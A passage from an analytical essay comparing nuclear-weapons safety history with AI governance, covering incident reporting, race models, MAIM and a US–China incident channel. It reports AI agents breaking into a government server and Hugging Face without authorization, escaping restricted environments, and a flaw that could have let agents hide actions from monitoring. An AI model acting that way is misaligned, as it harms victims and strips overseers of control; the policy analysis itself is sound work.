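| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute as well |

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI had written anything down, and the government's own systems had not detected the intruder either. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but a disclosure rule would not have. OpenAI eventually found the breach by searching back through what it described as billions of agent runs.

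The next 29 days are harder to excuse. The agent had found a fault in a government server that a human attacker might also have found, and only Services Australia could repair it. OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts is sensible, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line private warning in August and the details later.

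OpenAI eventually wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (the count starts on 18 June, the date in the United States) reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch here." Australia's procedures were not much better, since an email about a breach of a national health portal took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

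On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The framework puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", while the six reports came from faster ones. The delay makes sense because publishing the agent's route into the server before anyone had closed it would have helped other attackers. But it also means that the public hears last about incidents with outside victims. OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice of these incidents "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

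Anyone who read only the six reports would have had too favourable a view of OpenAI's agents. Voluntary publication always carries this risk, because the company chooses what to publish and when. Still, outsiders would know much less without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both found evidence in their own records of break-ins that some of the victims had missed.

A company that searches its records and reports what it finds gets angry headlines, so companies have an incentive not to look and to keep an apparently clean record. Australian officials are considering whether the breach was a criminal offence. A prosecution might make developers more careful about what their agents can access, but it might also discourage them from searching old logs. A law could reduce this problem by punishing companies more heavily for reporting late or failing to look than for incidents they find and report promptly.

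### Letting critics in while keeping secrets

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence from 2026 that critics can examine a company's secrets without revealing them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by investigators from METR and Redwood, but the public still learned how the agents had organized themselves and what they were apparently trying to do. Drell and his colleagues had balanced secrecy and disclosure in a similar way for nuclear warheads in 1990.

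The arrangement's weakness was its timing. OpenAI let the investigators in after the attack was public, and they concentrated on one week in July, so they were unlikely to come across a June breach in Australia.

Evaluators embedded in a company all year would have a better chance. One with access to every team's records might have connected what OpenAI's staff saw in May with the trouble in early July. Embedded evaluators might come to depend on the company's goodwill and stop asking unwelcome questions. That would be less likely if someone outside the company chose and paid them, and if they could take a concern to a regulator without the company's permission.

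Auditors have the narrower job of checking whether a company follows its own rules. They could test whether a supposedly offline system really is offline, which might have caught the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. Arnold's plan for high-risk models already includes government audits of data centers. He wants them mainly to stop theft, but the same inspectors could also look for ways a model could get out.

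Incident reporting is less burdensome than either. A rule could require developers to send the victim and a government office a short confidential notice within, say, three days of finding a break-in, and a full account later. In the Medicare case, notice would have come nearly four weeks sooner.

None of this helps much if managers know about a flaw and accept it, as officials did with the W69. Insiders then need a safe way to object. Kokotajlo wants employees to be free to criticize their company's safety case in public without the company vetting their words first. That would work for a published safety case, but an employee who objects to a secret training method also needs a cleared outsider who can hear the whole objection. Kokotajlo warns that if a president had already joined a secret AI project, his first thought about a whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The outsider should therefore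 not report to the people running the project.

These arrangements were at different stages in late 2026. OpenAI was using its reporting framework, but under its own policy, which it could presumably change. The METR and Redwood investigation had ended. Australia had set up a taskforce to review how its agencies respond to AI incidents, and the government planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age. The government audits and the access for thousands of outside researchers were proposals that Arnold and Kokotajlo made in 2025. OpenAI's framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, lacked a fixed deadline for notifying victims, the change that would help the next victim most.

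### Sharing safety methods with a rival

An American company's AI agent broke into a server in Australia, and a Chinese company's agent could just as easily break into one in the United States. The United States and China therefore each have some interest in the other's AI developers avoiding accidents, even as they compete.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines American attempts, some of them unsuccessful, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The complexity of the safety technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. Complex technology required much more trust because engineers from both countries had to work closely together, which could expose sensitive information.

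Sandia's safety designs show why complexity matters when one country helps another make its weapons safer. An engineer can explain in one sentence that a weak link should fail in a fire before the strong links do, without revealing anything about a particular warhead. But an engineer checking that this works in a particular warhead has to know what the parts are and where they sit. The country receiving help might also worry that a foreign safety device contained a hidden way to disable its weapons.

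Some lessons about AI are as easy to share as the weak-link principle. Anthropic could tell a Chinese laboratory to test whether a model can reach the internet before telling it that it is offline. OpenAI could warn that agents meant to work separately may set up a message board. Neither warning would reveal how the companies train their models.

A permissive action link for AI would be much harder to share. Hatz notes that Ding's findings help to judge whether this proposal is feasible. A lock that kept an AI system from acting without authorization would have to fit that system, so engineers helping a rival install one might need to learn how the rival's most advanced models run. Some safety methods would also make the rival's models more useful. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it follow instructions to attack a network more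 reliably.

The United States and China currently have little trust in each other. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed their official cooperation on nuclear security, ten years after they jointly opened a center for it outside Beijing. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026. If Ding is right, unofficial meetings like this could probably pass on simple lessons about AI accidents, but not methods that require each side to open its systems to the other.

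Some of that exchange might have to begin in private. Zaidi and Dafoe are mostly critical of secrecy, but they note that it can let leaders make cooperative offers that a hostile public would punish, as it did when President Nixon approached China. A Chinese or American official might admit a serious AI accident to the other government well before admitting it at home.

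## Would racing for advanced AI, or threatening to sabotage a rival, repeat the Cold War's dangers?

Governments will find it hard to share lessons about AI accidents while competing to build the most powerful systems first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a country as racing if it acts mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The Cold War missile buildup was similar, and fear of a missile gap that didn't exist helped speed it up.

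### Why each team cuts corners

A race can push careful people to take risks that none of them wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how this happens with a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

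A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and have both set their safety at 0.6. Neither knows its own skill or its rival's, only that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.6 more to it than losing, so this adds about 0.006 to its expected payoff. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team is slightly better off making the cut, and the other team has the same incentive.

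The teams stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Half of these races end in disaster, although both teams would have been better off agreeing to be careful.

In general, with n teams, enmity e, and skill between 0 and µ, the chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's skill is

1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

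or zero if µ is at least e × n. A larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
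| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which complicates the argument that rivals should tell each other how capable their models are. When everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses only 0.1. Disclosure therefore makes a race safer when the leader is far ahead, but more dangerous when the lead is small.

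In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers effectively didn't know even their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 know much more about their own models than about their rivals' unreleased ones, so they are probably closest to the middle column. Moving from there to full disclosure lowers the risk in the third row and raises it in the fourth.

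The percentages depend on the model's simplified assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that every precaution slows a team down, that there is a single finish line, and that no team can wait for better safety methods. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, it also assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. But some precautions make a product better. A customer would pay more for an agent that reliably stays within its task, so safety of that kind might help a company win.

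### When safety work raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which competitors can wait. Two states are developing a technology that could give the first successful user a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or hold off until it understands the technology better. A state that deploys chooses between the most powerful version it knows how to build and a weaker version that it understands well. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

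Making the powerful version safer can then increase the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the powerful version has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance. A cautious state uses the weaker one. If engineers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15 percent, the state may find that acceptable and switch to it. Its risk would triple from 5 to 15 percent, even though neither version had become more dangerous.

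In one example in the draft, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, neither state deploys anything unless the one behind catches up. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they can. Safety work that lowers the chance per attempt from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Lowering it further reduces the risk again.

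This result depends on states holding back in the first place. If enmity is high, they may already be using the most dangerous version, and then making it safer simply helps. The result also assumes that a shared disaster is worse than losing and that each state can see how far the other has got. The model favors waiting because it assumes that a state that learns enough can eventually deploy with no risk, and nobody knows whether that is true of advanced AI.

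The result is a reason to decide in advance how safe a system must be before anyone deploys it, so that a modest safety improvement doesn't become an excuse to deploy. It is a poor argument against safety research itself.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a clear lead can make a race more dangerous. A capable state that is somewhat behind and hates to lose may cut corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level may have no need to gamble. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a long American lead, which would give the United States time to be careful but might also make China less careful. A disaster in either country could harm both.

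*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people choose unsafe development more often when they are behind in a race. Participants in the experiment also reacted to what their opponent had just done. People playing a game have far less to lose than governments do, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

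### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking) would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument, and also assumes that governments understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. It argues that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

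A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require the ability to stop it from retaliating. China and Russia would therefore see an American project much as Wohlstetter saw Soviet missiles, as a threat to their second strike. They would have a reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

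It's hard to see how the United States could avoid this. If its rivals didn't realize what superintelligence could do, they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race them. It would struggle to hide the project, because the data centers, their electricity use and the researchers' movements would all be visible. If its rivals held off because they expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

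The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene, and no one would gain a decisive advantage. The argument for racing therefore depends on AI improving very suddenly, which would give its developers the least time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their government.

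Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma," in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| What your country gets | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is better if 10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9. On these numbers, a 12 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough.

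But the result depends heavily on the 2, the value of winning the race alone, so the disagreement is mostly about how bad winning would be. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think even the winner would probably suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Somebody more confident in American engineers might put it at 9, and then cooperating is better only if the chance that the rival cooperates exceeds 50 percent. If winning alone is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and being certain that the rival had stopped would only make racing more attractive.

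### A rival who will not stop

Katzke and Futerman give one of the best objections to their own argument. Suppose the United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20 percent chance of building one, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build superintelligence.

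The example leaves out the war that racing might provoke. If racing also carried an independent 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be nearly 24 percent, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to below 10 percent would also make holding back safer. But a government that is sure its rival will continue has little reason to wait.

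*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this objection more general. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage, and the players race however large the possible catastrophe is, because a shared catastrophe is a weak deterrent. If your rival is about to deploy a system as dangerous as yours, waiting leaves you exposed to the disaster and ensures that the rival gets the advantage if the system works.

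Katzke and Futerman think verification can solve this. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could supply more evidence. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, because each side would hold back if it were fairly confident the other was doing the same.

Katzke and Futerman also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which seems too optimistic. A government could race without announcing anything, by letting private companies carry on. In 2026 the companies developing the most capable models also sold chatbots and coding tools. Satellite images can reveal that a company has built a huge data center, but not whether its computers are serving customers or training a system meant to overturn nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would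 become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

A government might also race for other reasons. Hatz describes a study of the Space Race that emphasized prestige. Leaders who race for prestige don't need to believe that winning would bring a decisive military advantage, so showing them where that belief leads may not change their minds.

### One project or several?

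Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer competitors usually means less risk in their model. A single American project could reduce risk in this way, but putting the government in charge could also make China more hostile. With µ at 1 and nobody knowing anyone's skill, three teams with enmity 0.5 have a 33 percent chance of disaster. If two of them merge and enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 50 percent.

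A single project would be easier to guard against spies, and its leaders could slow down without losing to another American company. But it would also be easier to destroy in one attack, as Katzke and Futerman point out, and it would give a very small group control of the country's most powerful system. No second American team would be there to notice a mistake the first had missed.

An international project including China could reduce the number of competitors and the enmity between them. But its engineers would have to share methods that each government now guards, and Ding's work on nuclear safety suggests that sharing them requires far more trust than the two countries have. For the near future, several companies under the same safety rules look less risky than one secret national project. The rules would have to be strict enough that no company could get ahead by ignoring them.

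### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, expect rivals to threaten each other's AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. A country that tries to build AI capable of dominating the others should expect them to disable the project, for example with a cyberattack, and that expectation may deter it from trying.

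MAIM's proponents say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. States can already sabotage AI projects, so refusing to discuss the threat won't remove it. They contrast MAIM with proposals to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, and argue that MAIM, if carefully maintained, could discourage dangerous projects without leading to escalation.

This is a fair defence of studying the idea, but the comparison with mutual assured destruction is less convincing. A submarine can retaliate after an attack, so a president who doubts a warning can wait. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its AI, because if superintelligence is decisive, no response will work afterwards. MAIM therefore requires leaders to act on a prediction, which makes it closer to launch on warning.

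The prediction would also be hard to check. No sensor can detect an attempt to dominate the world with AI the way a satellite can detect the heat of a rocket engine. Leaders would have to rely on signs such as a new data center, a jump in electricity use, a spy's report of surprising test results, or well-known researchers going quiet. A company might produce all of these signs while developing a better coding tool.

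Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 18 of them, but they also flag 98 of the 980 harmless projects. Only about 16 percent of the flagged projects are then dangerous, which is too weak a basis for starting a nuclear war.

Sabotage does much less harm, though, so it requires less proof. If missing a real bid would be ten times as bad as disabling a harmless project, a government should act whenever the chance of a real bid exceeds about 9 percent. It would therefore sabotage all 116 flagged projects, 98 of them by mistake. Each mistake might do limited damage, but every victim would have a reason to retaliate.

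A mistaken attack on a rival's training run might also never be recognized as a mistake. In the false alarm of 3 June 1980, officers could see that no missiles had landed. But a government that disables a training run can't find out what the finished model would have done, so its officials can always claim that they prevented a disaster, and they would learn very little from their false alarms.

Leaders would have more time than a president facing a missile attack, at least in the early stages. Data centers take years to build, which leaves room for questions, inspections and private warnings. But the time could shrink quickly in the later stages. The decisive advantage that would justify sabotage requires AI that improves suddenly, and Kokotajlo guessed that companies may keep a new capability to themselves for months. A government that relied on public announcements could act too late,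 and a government aware of that risk might attack much earlier, on weaker evidence.

The accidents of 2026 add a danger familiar to Cold War planners, that a rival could mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government server without orders from anyone at the company. If one of those servers had belonged to a Chinese AI laboratory, and the Chinese government already expected American sabotage, the break-in would have looked like the sabotage it expected. A Chinese AI agent could cause the same confusion by breaking into an American laboratory's servers. Even an ordinary software fault that ruined a training run might lead the laboratory to suspect a rival.

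MAIM has an advantage over launch on warning. A limited cyberattack need not kill anyone, and the victim may be able to repair the damage, so leaders would have a chance to correct a mistake before it led to war. Threatening sabotage would also be better than a surprise missile attack on a data center. But these benefits require both countries to agree on which projects are unacceptable and how far a response may go. According to a footnote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), opinions of the proposal differ, and one critic, David Abecassis, has set out changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

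Choosing cooperation over MAIM doesn't entirely remove the problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence may need no formal enforcement, since "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough." That deterrent would also depend on each government being able to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. Inspections would at least give governments better evidence than spying, and a way to ask questions before acting.

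### What companies did under pressure

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This is close to what Armstrong's model predicts when every team knows its position in the race, because the leader is careful in proportion to its lead. The company can easily defend the change, since if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take its place, leaving the world no safer. But if every developer adopts the same rule, nobody pauses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

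OpenAI's behaviour later in the year fits the model less well. It had paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

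The September pause helped OpenAI find security flaws. It set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also discovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in its own systems and told Brotli's developers about the flaw.

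But an 11-day pause would use up less than a fifth of a two-month lead, while Aschenbrenner imagined a country stopping for six months. The pause shows that a leading company will accept a short delay after a frightening incident. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would wait half a year while a competitor caught up.

OpenAI also had reasons for caution that the race models leave out. In those models a disaster hurts all the competitors, but a break-in by OpenAI's agents mainly hurts OpenAI and the victims. By October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and it could expect angry customers, investigations and perhaps lawsuits. Companies may therefore be more careful about accidents with an identifiable victim than about a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause would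 strengthen this incentive but would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

The restart also resembles the pattern Stafford and colleagues described, since better safeguards allowed riskier work to begin again. Whether the total risk rose depends on how good the repairs were and how much more capable the next models are. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

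### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after President Trump's preferred term for the technology. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

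On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models.

Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi had similarly urged cooperation to keep AI "under human control," according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

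But the agreement is vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Trump said that minimal safety measures would be good, but when reporters asked which ones, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). A human with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still count as "involved," much as a president would have under launch on warning.

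The race continued in the meantime. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Countries can compete and still maintain an incident channel, since rivals most need a way to explain their accidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

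VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that it should cover AI agents that break into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's approach would produce many more messages, most of them about minor incidents, but it would give officials practice before a crisis. It would also cover the case that matters most for MAIM, in which an agent accidentally enters a rival AI laboratory's systems and does no visible harm.

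Telling a rival that an incident was an accident helps only if the rival believes it, and a government that had sabotaged the rival's project would have good reason to say the same thing. To be believed, the sender might have to provide records of what the agent did and why, which could reveal how its developer trains and monitors models. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could prepare by agreeing in advance on a small set of records to share, such as the agent's instructions and a list of the computers it contacted, with the rest removed.

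Triolo also points out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because officials can't warn a rival about one they haven't heard about. Apparently, nobody at OpenAI knew for weeks that its agent had broken into the Australian server. If the server had been in China, Beijing could have discovered the intrusion, traced it to an American company and asked Washington for an explanation that American officials didn't have.

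## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fail?

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in many ways, but a difference weakens a Cold War warning only if it removes the cause of the original problem. Bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board because SAC kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock, and AI companies do nothing similar. But the W69 warhead stayed on alert because officials who wanted a weapon ready tolerated a known flaw, which could happen with almost any technology.

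### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four groups.

| Subject | Nuclear history they use | A lesson they draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | The discovery of fission, the first bombs and the failed plans for international control | A plan that preserves one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals |
| Strategy between rival states | Deterrence, arms races, efforts to stop the spread of weapons | Governments could restrict advanced chips as they restrict bomb materials |
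| International agreements | Arms control treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspectors will find software much harder to check than uranium |
| Safety rules at home | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should have to show that a risk is below a set limit |

None of these groups deals mainly with accidents involving nuclear weapons, the history that matters most for judging security-first policies.

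The works agree on the main differences. AI is software, so it is hard to detect or count. It changes faster than nuclear technology did, private companies lead its development, and it has uses throughout the economy. People also disagree about how dangerous it is.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful as a warning, even if it isn't a model to copy. Researchers use nuclear history to find concepts, to learn what failed, and to show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously. After 1945, for example, diplomats discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz adds that people also learn something when they discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

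That last point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody needs to study atomic inspectors to see that files are harder to count than uranium. History is more useful when it shows something surprising about people. Few would have guessed, for example, that a dangerous warhead could stay on alert while some 5,000 people with clearances heard about it. Hatz thinks a "minimal commonality" is enough for a warning, but the same cause also has to be at work in both technologies, however different they are otherwise.

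Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations. These criteria make sense for a collection of lessons, but they probably excluded some researchers who think there are no lessons to draw. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether they should use it.

Some officials treat nuclear history as a model for AI. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) objects that nuclear thinking inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, warns that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack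 could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

### A system that can act

An AI agent may look for a way around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, which a warhead cannot do. Nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, while AI developers also have to control a system that might outwit them. This difference is one of the main objections to the nuclear comparison in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy.

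This strengthens the Cold War warning about safeguards. At Goldsboro, the breakup of the bomber happened to reproduce enough of the conditions of a deliberate drop to defeat most of the bomb's safety devices. A capable agent could create the right conditions on purpose, and it could keep trying. If a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any single accident or attempt, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once.

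The closest nuclear precedent for a misaligned AI system is a disloyal crew member, not a faulty switch. The two-person rule guarded against disloyal crew members, but it would achieve much less with two copies of one AI model, because both would probably have the same fault.

An AI system can also refuse to do something dangerous, which a warhead can't. Developers can't yet make models do this reliably, but if they could, the model itself would be a safeguard. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another carried on.

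### No agreed remedy

By the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers knew how to make a warhead much safer in a fire, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for AI misalignment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concludes that current safety methods can't guarantee that the most advanced models will behave reliably in military use.

They also think AI lacks the kind of measurement that made nuclear agreements possible. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts from either country could check the reading. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence of safety that all experts would accept.

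This difference makes it harder to blame AI developers the way one can blame the officials responsible for the W69. A company with a misaligned model may not be neglecting a repair, because none may exist. But the difference strengthens the warning about haste. In 1974 the government needed time to install parts that engineers already understood, whereas AI developers need time to find out what would work, and they may not know how much. Delay alone won't solve the problem, because somebody has to use the time for research and some faults may appear only in more capable models.

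The nuclear precautions that required no new parts apply most directly to AI. The government could have taken the W69 off alert bombers before anyone repaired it. Similarly, a developer can keep a model off the internet, or not release it, without knowing how to fix its flaws.

The burden of proof is harder to transfer to AI. The House Armed Services Committee's panel thought that, in a dispute, somebody should have to prove that a nuclear weapon was safe. Warhead designers could at least try to prove this, because they had a numerical limit and could burn circuit boards to see what happened. Applying the same rule to misalignment today might prevent companies from deploying any very powerful AI system. That may be the right policy, but it would be far stricter than the nuclear rule.

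### Copies that nobody can recall

Helping another country build a nuclear weapon in secret is difficult. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border. Model weights are computer files, so they are much easier to move. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes how fast AI can spread as the key difference between the two technologies.

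The difference that most clearly favours putting security first is that guarding model weights also protects the developer's ability to correct a mistake, while guarding a warhead against thieves did little to stop it exploding in a fire. The government could recall and repair every faulty W72 warhead, but a company that found a dangerous fault in a stolen model could repair only its own copy.

The danger would also grow as the thief passed the model on. If 20 groups had copies, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident (another invented figure), the chance of at least one serious accident a year would be about 18 percent.

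This argument applies only to models that their owners keep private. Some companies publish their models' weights, and the Trump administration supports this because it wants other countries to adopt American AI. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero found that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. Once a public model can do the same things as a private one, stealing the private one adds little danger.

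### Minutes and weeks

A president who received a missile warning had minutes to respond, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model usually has weeks. If a safety test gives a worrying result, managers can repeat it, consult outsiders or wait. Launch on warning is therefore a poor comparison for most decisions about training and release. When companies do hurry, it is usually because of a schedule or a competitor, so the rushed Minuteman program is a closer comparison.

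Automated cyber defence may be an exception, because a program that detects an intrusion might have only seconds to limit the damage. If two countries' programs responded to each other in turn, with one move every two seconds, they would make 300 moves in the ten minutes an officer might need to understand the first alert. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, specialists in automatic control warned as early as 1960 that human control might be "nullified by the slowness of our actions."

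SAC's rules for bombers suggest a partial remedy. Crews could start their engines on a doubtful warning but needed further orders to attack. Similarly, a defence program could disconnect its own side's computers automatically but need a person's approval to attack anyone else's. This would work less well if disconnecting the computers shut down a hospital or a power grid.

AI may also leave leaders less time in a nuclear crisis. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to use AI to help commanders interpret information and act faster. The plan also aims to bring nuclear command and control into the same network. If that happens, launch on warning would be more than an analogy, because AI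 would be part of the system that warns the president.

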